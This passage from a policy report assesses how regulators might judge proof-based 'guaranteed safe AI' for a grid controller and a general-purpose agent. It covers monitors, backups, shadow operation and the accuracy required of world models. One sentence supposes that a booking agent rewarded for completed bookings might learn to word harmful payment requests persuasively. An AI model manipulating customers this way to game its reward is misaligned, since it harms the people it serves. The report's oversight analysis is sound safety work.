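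Independent evidence can reduce doubt about the model. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider has three arguments, and each later one matters only if the earlier ones are wrong. First, several physical theories imply that any tiny black holes would quickly decay. Second, if they did not decay, they would probably keep an electric charge, and any dangerous ones would already have harmed the Earth because cosmic rays create them too. Third, if they lost their charge, those that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see.

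If two arguments for a world model each have a 1% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is one in 10,000. Real arguments are seldom so independent. Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but much less than it would have if their errors had been independent, partly because the same inputs were difficult for every team. Similarly, two teams modelling the tank from the same building plans would both miss a pipe that was not on the plans. If the second team repeated one in five of the first team's mistakes, the chance of both being wrong would be one in 500.

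A backup system allows a more reliable form of multiplication, which *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes as simple enough for any engineer to calculate. Suppose tests on the real tank show that its main controller fails in at most one in 1,000 uses, and a very simple backup has at least a 99% chance of being free of faults. Both can fail together only if the main controller fails and the backup has a fault, so the risk per use is at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. The engineers do not have to assume that the two systems tend to fail on different inputs, since a faultless backup handles every input. They do have to make sure that their two estimates do not depend on the same mistaken belief. The 99% must also cover the world model behind the backup, because a pipe missing from that model would count as a fault.

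### Whether the doubt is only a guess

Critics can object that all these calculations rest on invented numbers. Nobody has a population of similar world models in which to count the wrong ones, so "1% doubt" may only express a feeling. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that some practitioners they respect oppose assigning probabilities to design faults, seeing it as a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. Bishop and colleagues also accept that experts find it hard to state even one or two such probabilities and are very poor at judging extreme ones.

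One reply is that there is no better alternative. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on the risks of AI, argues that risk managers who must make a decision always have to work with imprecise, contested expert estimates. Littlewood and Strigini add that people who disagree about which safety practices work best are already disagreeing about probabilities, whether or not they write them down.

Ord and colleagues apply the objection to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are mistaken and that readers should take safety reports at face value. A reader who would otherwise have raised a risk estimate from 10^-9 to 10^-6 should then settle on 0.9 × 10^-9 + 0.1 × 10^-6, or about 10^-7, which is still a hundred times the original estimate.

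These replies are convincing when a regulator uses the doubt to question a very small number. If a developer claims a risk of one in a million on the strength of a proof alone, the regulator can ask why fewer than one in a million comparable world models would have a serious mistake. Nobody can support that claim, and the regulator can see this without knowing whether the true share is 0.1% or 5%. The replies are much weaker when a developer uses the doubt to win approval. If the developer argues that the doubt is 0.1% and that a total risk of 0.1% is therefore acceptable, the argument depends entirely on a figure that nobody can check.

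Better records would make the figure less of a guess. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Developers of guaranteed safe AI could start collecting such data on small systems, where they would soon discover mistakes in the world model.

British nuclear regulators have a way to reduce the doubt without putting a number on it. The safety principles they reissued in 2006 require a team independent of the supplier to check the finished software, and an independent assessment of the test programme. After Sizewell B received its licence, an advisory study group discussed requiring developers to be "as confident as reasonably practicable" in their safety claims, but nobody had adopted that idea by the time of Bishop and colleagues' paper.

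## How the frameworks would judge two guaranteed safe AI proposals

Two imaginary developers apply for approval, each relying on a proof. One has an AI controller that balances a regional electricity grid by deciding every five minutes how much each power plant should produce. The other has a general-purpose AI agent that carries out tasks for members of the public. Every verdict on these cases is an inference. Of the frameworks, the FDA draft on AI models for drug decisions is the closest in subject, but it doesn't discuss formal proofs. Laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, may set their own requirements for simulations or proofs, which both developers would have to check separately.

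### What grid operators already require of models

The grid developer would start with an advantage, because grid operators already depend on models and have rules for checking them. Engineers simulate how a power plant will respond to a failed line or a voltage jump because they can't cause a serious fault on a working grid to find out.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved new modelling standards for the United States on 19 February 2026, according to Texas RE's *IBR Standards Under FERC Order 901* (2026). Under the standards approved in FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026), planners will have to compare their model of the grid with the grid's actual behaviour at least once every 24 months, both for steady operation and for the response to a disturbance.

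Plant owners must also validate their models. NERC's *Verification and Validation of Dynamic Models and Data* (2025) is a late draft of one of the standards, so its timetable may differ slightly from the final one. The owner compares the plant's model with measurements from a staged test or a real disturbance, and the planner has 90 days to accept or reject it. The owner must send an updated model within 180 days of any change that alters the plant's response, and must repeat the process within 10 years. The draft sets no general limit on how far the model may differ from the measurements.

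FERC also approved a definition of "model verification" as checking a model's structure and settings against the equipment's design documents. This differs from both the simulation engineers' meaning and the logicians'.

Australia does set a tolerance, in the *Power Systems Model Guidelines* (2023) published by its market operator, AEMO. Engineers record a plant's power many times between the start of a disturbance and the moment the plant settles. In 95% of these samples, the measured power may differ from the simulated power by no more than 10% of the total change. If a plant's output falls by 40 megawatts, the model must be right to within 4 megawatts in those 95%. But out of 200 samples, the model could be wrong by any amount on ten under this criterion, whereas a safety proof needs an error limit that holds for all 200.

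Two other Australian rules would suit a world model better. A model must not keep running smoothly in conditions that would make the real plant unstable or shut it down. Owners must also keep recording the plant's responses after it passes its on-site tests, because some responses are hard to check until a disturbance happens. If a model is too inaccurate, AEMO can restrict how the plant operates until the owner corrects the model. An AI regulator could use the same penalty, which is milder than withdrawing approval and quicker than waiting for a new proof.

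Collecting the evidence would sometimes be dangerous. The American standards require detailed models of very fast electrical events for solar farms, wind farms and batteries, but they exempt older plants whose manufacturers no longer support such models. Several grid operators objected that they could not assess reliability accurately without these models. NERC, which writes the standards, replied that to build them, owners would have to stress their plants deliberately, which could endanger the grid. FERC kept the exemption, partly because planners can substitute generic models. A world model of the whole grid would probably contain some of these generic models, and a proof would be least trustworthy where it depended on them.

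### The assumption that failed in Spain

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in the most severe European blackout in over 20 years. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes it as the first ever caused by overvoltage. At 12:32:57, plants producing 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada. Plants producing another 1,655 megawatts followed over the next 20 seconds. Many plants had been absorbing reactive power, which raises the voltage when there is too much of it, so each disconnection pushed the voltage higher and triggered more disconnections. At 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco also disconnected.

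The Spanish grid operator's usual calculations for that day assumed, as they always did, that every plant complied with the regulations, according to Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025). The operator later concluded that some plants had not absorbed the reactive power the rules required, and that others had disconnected at voltages they should have tolerated.

Red Eléctrica had an obvious interest in blaming the plants, but the 49-member expert panel, whose chairs came from two unaffected grid operators, also found that some generators had not followed the requirements. It found many protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid. The panel lists other causes, including renewable plants whose controls did not respond to the voltage and equipment that operators had to switch by hand.

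A proof that assumed every plant obeyed the rules could have been valid, and the blackout would still have happened. The developer of an AI controller could avoid this by letting plants in the world model break the rules, but would then have to prove the grid safe with far less help from them. If the model keeps the assumption, somebody has to test whether the plants obey.

The safety specification could have been wrong too. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal. The panel lists the small margin between Spain's limit and the voltage at which plants disconnect as one of the causes. A controller proven to keep the voltage below 435 kilovolts could still leave the grid in a state where a small disturbance would start a cascade.

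### The model risk of a grid controller

A suitable question of interest is whether the controller's decisions can black out the region, either in normal operation or after a stated set of equipment failures. Grid engineers traditionally require a grid to survive the loss of any one component, a rule called N-1. Red Eléctrica reports that the events of April 2025 far exceeded the N-1 rule, so a regulator would probably want the question to cover several failures at once.

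If the proof is the only evidence, the world model's influence is as high as it can be. The decision consequence is also high, because a regional blackout could kill people who depend on electrical medical equipment. This case would be high risk on the FDA's grid and in the top right corner of NASA's.

Now suppose the developer adds a run-time monitor, a backup controller and a year of *shadow operation*, in which the main controller makes decisions that nobody carries out while human operators run the grid. Ammann has in mind a similar arrangement for physical systems, with one certificate for the combined behaviour of the main controller, monitor and backup. The influence of the original world model might then fall to medium on the FDA's scale or moderate on NASA's.

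A blackout would still be catastrophic, though, and NASA's matrix gives a red cell for moderate influence combined with a catastrophic consequence. The model therefore remains a clear candidate for every requirement in the standard. The rating drops to yellow only if influence is minor or negligible. The extra evidence would make the whole application much stronger, but the developer would still have to do most of the work on the world model.

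Shadow operation is also weaker evidence than it looks. It shows what the controller would have done, but not how the grid would have responded, because the operators did something else. A year of shadow operation would reveal common errors, but even if no decision looked suspicious, it could easily have missed the rare combination of failures that causes a blackout, just as sampling a batch of vials could miss a single bad one.

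### The evidence for the grid model

The table gives the evidence that each group of frameworks would probably require for the grid controller.

| Subject | FDA and NASA | Reactor regulation | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software correctness | Tests against exact solutions; estimates of numerical error | The same, plus checks on any calculation outside the main program | A sound proof tool; a comparison of the installed controller with the one in the proof |
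| Validation | Agreement with the real grid in representative conditions | Separate tests of individual plants, then comparisons with whole-grid disturbances | Results that would have been unlikely if the model were wrong |
| Applicability | A list of gaps between the tested conditions and the intended ones | Reasons to expect the same direction of error in the tests and on the grid | Support for the claim that nothing else can depart from the model |
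| Uncertainty | Uncertainty in the results, set against the distance to the voltage limit | A stated probability and confidence, with the number of runs fixed beforehand | A record of the remaining doubts and their combined effect |
| Independent review | The plan shown to the regulator before testing; a technical review | Review of the whole method by the regulator's staff | A separate team that argues the controller is unsafe |
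| Re-assessment after change | Repetition of the steps that the change affects | Annual reports of accumulated changes, and faster reports of large ones | Reopened objections; continued monitoring of the assumptions |

The developer could meet most of the requirements for software with existing methods, and the proof itself would help meet them. Validation would take much longer. Under the FDA draft, test data should be independent of the data used to develop the model, for example from a different clinical trial or manufacturing batch. The nearest equivalent for a grid would be data from disturbances that happened after the developer finished the model. A region might have many small disturbances in a year and no large ones, so the developer would soon know how accurate the model is on ordinary days but little about its accuracy on the worst days.

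Individual plants are easier to test. An engineer can change a plant's voltage setting slightly and measure the response, or check in a factory when the protection equipment would disconnect the plant. These tests resemble the separate-effects tests in reactor regulation, and they address the kind of mistake that Red Eléctrica made. But they don't show how hundreds of plants will affect one another. For that, the developer would need recordings of real disturbances, such as the one in Spain, ideally from several grids.

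If people must approve the controller's decisions, the FDA draft would have the developer evaluate the people and the AI together. An operator who approves 288 sensible decisions a day may well approve the next one without reading it. It would therefore be wrong to treat human approval as an independent safeguard without measuring how often operators catch bad decisions.

The rules on changes would need to be stricter. Under the American draft, an owner may take 180 days to report a new protection setting, and during that time a proof about the grid could rest on a false assumption. Australia requires a revised model before it accepts the performance standards for an altered plant, which would work much better for a proof. Alternatively, the world model could allow every setting that the plant's equipment permits. The proof would then still hold after any change of setting, but the controller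 would have to run the grid more cautiously.

### How accurate the grid model would have to be

Suppose that the regulator accepts at most one major failure in 10,000 years. A controller that decides every five minutes makes 12 × 24 × 365 = 105,120 decisions a year, or about 1.05 billion in 10,000 years. If every error in the model counts as a major failure, the chance of an error per decision, ε, must satisfy

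ε ≤ 1 / (105,120 × 10,000) ≈ 9.5 × 10^-10

or about one in a billion. Even this assumes that the proof itself allows no risk at all.

Showing such a rate with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 3/ε decisions without an error, or roughly 30,000 years of operation. Faster decisions would not shorten the test, because a controller that decided every minute would produce five times as much evidence a year but would also need an error rate five times lower. The test always takes about three times as long as the interval that the regulator wants between failures. Testing on a hundred similar grids at once would still take 300 years, and the model would have to be equally accurate for all of them.

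The developer can close part of the gap with a sound over-approximation. Suppose the model predicts that a plant's output will fall by 40 megawatts after a fault. If the proof covers every fall between 20 and 60 megawatts, it still applies when the real fall is 45. Some of these ranges follow from physics, since a plant can't deliver more power than its generators can produce and its cables can carry.

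Physical limits don't help with behaviour that depends on software or settings. In a few minutes, a technician can change the voltage at which a solar farm disconnects, and a software update might change it on thousands of farms at once. The world model would therefore have to allow for many simultaneous disconnections. Spain lost more than one plant within 20 seconds, so a model that allowed for the loss of any one plant but never more would have been false there.

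A backup controller that can rescue the grid from any bad decision helps more. The yearly risk is then at most the expected number of hazardous decisions per year times the chance of a fault in the backup, as with the water tank's backup. The table gives three ways to reach one failure in 10,000 years.

| Hazardous decisions by the main controller | Error per decision (ε) | Error-free years that would show this | Highest acceptable chance of a fault in the backup |
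|---|---|---|---|
| At most one a year | 10^-5 | 3 | 1 in 10,000 |
| At most one in 100 years | 10^-7 | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| At most one in 10,000 years | 10^-9 | 30,000 | No backup necessary |

The middle row seems the most practical. A hundred similar grids could supply the 300 years of testing in three years, or physical limits could replace some of the testing. Engineers might reasonably be 99% sure that a very simple backup has no faults, especially with a proof about its program. Justifying 99.99% would be much harder, because the backup's own world model could also be wrong. If both controllers assume that every plant obeys the rules, and that assumption is false, both could fail together.

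The backup also has to be fast. Automated tools that warn operators of possible failures typically run every 5 or 10 minutes, according to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), but the Spanish cascade took 24 seconds. A monitor that checked the grid only when the controller made its next decision would probably have missed the whole event. Handing control back to human operators would not have worked either. At 12:32, they had connected about 58% of the capacity of the devices that absorb reactive power on the Spanish grid, and they didn't have time to switch on the rest by hand.

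A backup can respond quickly but in the wrong way. The emergency systems in Spain and Portugal automatically cut off some customers, which helps when a grid has too little power, but ENTSO-E reports that this could not stop a blackout caused by overvoltage. The backup's designers would have to anticipate failures from too much voltage as well as too little power, and its proof would have to cover both.

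A regulator could therefore reasonably allow shadow operation soon after the developer validates the model in ordinary conditions. The next stage might be control over a small part of the grid, with limits on how far the controller could change each plant's output. This would show how the grid responds to the controller's decisions, which shadow operation can't do. Control of the whole region would need a separate, fast backup and repeated checks on the plants. The frameworks don't support approving full regional control on the proof alone.

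### A general-purpose agent among people

The second developer's agent can send messages, spend money, write programs and hire people. Its proof certificate puts the chance of serious harm to anyone below one in a million per year, relative to a world model that includes the agent's users and everyone they deal with.

The first step of the assessment is already difficult. "Will the agent harm anyone?" is as broad as the FDA's example of a bad question, but any narrower question leaves out most of what the agent is for. The context of use is also hard to state, because "any lawful task, for anyone" doesn't identify the situations the model has to represent, so nobody can say which observations would be relevant to the model. A reviewer following the FDA's approach would have to return the application before looking at the proof.

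If the regulator carried on anyway, the model risk would be high on both counts. Even the second of NASA's validation levels requires a model's key outputs to agree with data from a sufficiently similar system. For this agent, those outputs include what people do after they read a message, and no one has a validated model of that. If the model instead let people react in any way at all, there would be no useful bound, as with the chatbot.

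The conditions of use would also keep changing. Dalrymple points out in the plan for the ARIA programme that users can build a deployed AI model into larger programs, in far more combinations than anyone can test. People would learn to trust the agent more, or to exploit it. Evidence from the first month might predict the second year poorly, and a new version of the agent could make that evidence irrelevant.

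A widely used agent would produce plenty of data. If a million people each had it do 20 things a day, it would take 7.3 billion actions a year. If the regulator accepted one serious harm a year, three years without any would be statistically sufficient. The bigger problems are that the developer would have to release the agent to collect the evidence, and would have to recognise every harm. A person who loses money after following a plausible suggestion may never connect the two. For a catastrophe that must not happen more than once in 10,000 years, the test would again take 30,000 years, however many people used the agent.

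The developer could make a much stronger case for a narrower claim. Suppose the agent only books travel, and the claim is that no payment above £500 leaves a customer's account unless the customer enters a code. The world model then has to describe the payment software and the computers that run it, but not the customer's psychology. Engineers can prove the claim about the software, attack the system to look for false assumptions, and check that the installed program is the one in the proof.

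The proof would not show that customers understand what they are approving, but that question is narrow enough to test. If about 3,000 people each received one harmful request and none approved it, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than one person in 1,000 would do so in the same conditions. The test would have to include requests that the agent had worded as persuasively as it could, because an agent rewarded for completed bookings might learn to write them that way. The result would apply only to payments, not to the messages the agent sends or the people it hires.

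### Decisions that each level of world model could support

Dalrymple and colleagues' six levels of world model don't require validation, so a regulator couldn't rely on the level alone. A model with a formal link to the laws of physics but the wrong voltage settings would deserve less trust than a machine-written model that had correctly predicted a hundred disturbances. The table pairs each level with the evidence a regulator would still need. The uses are inferences from the frameworks and assume that the developer can state a definite context of use, so none covers the unrestricted release of a general-purpose agent.

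| Level | World model | Most that it could reasonably support | Evidence still necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions hidden in the data and code | No decision that relies on a proof about outcomes | Ordinary tests, for supervised use only |
| 1 | Black-box simulator | A search for possible failures | A check of each suspected failure on the real system |
| 2 | Machine-generated causal models that people can test | Shadow operation, or advice that an expert checks | Agreement with independent data from the same system |
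| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | A limited, reversible trial with a monitor and a backup | Validation in the trial's conditions; a search for omissions by a separate team |
| 4 | Model with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of physical laws | Routine control of a well-understood physical system, with an independent backup | Measured limits for every component; results from the limited trial; new checks after each change |
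| 5 | None; the claim holds in every possible world | Limits on what a program can output, such as a cap on payments | Evidence that the installed program and hardware match the proof |
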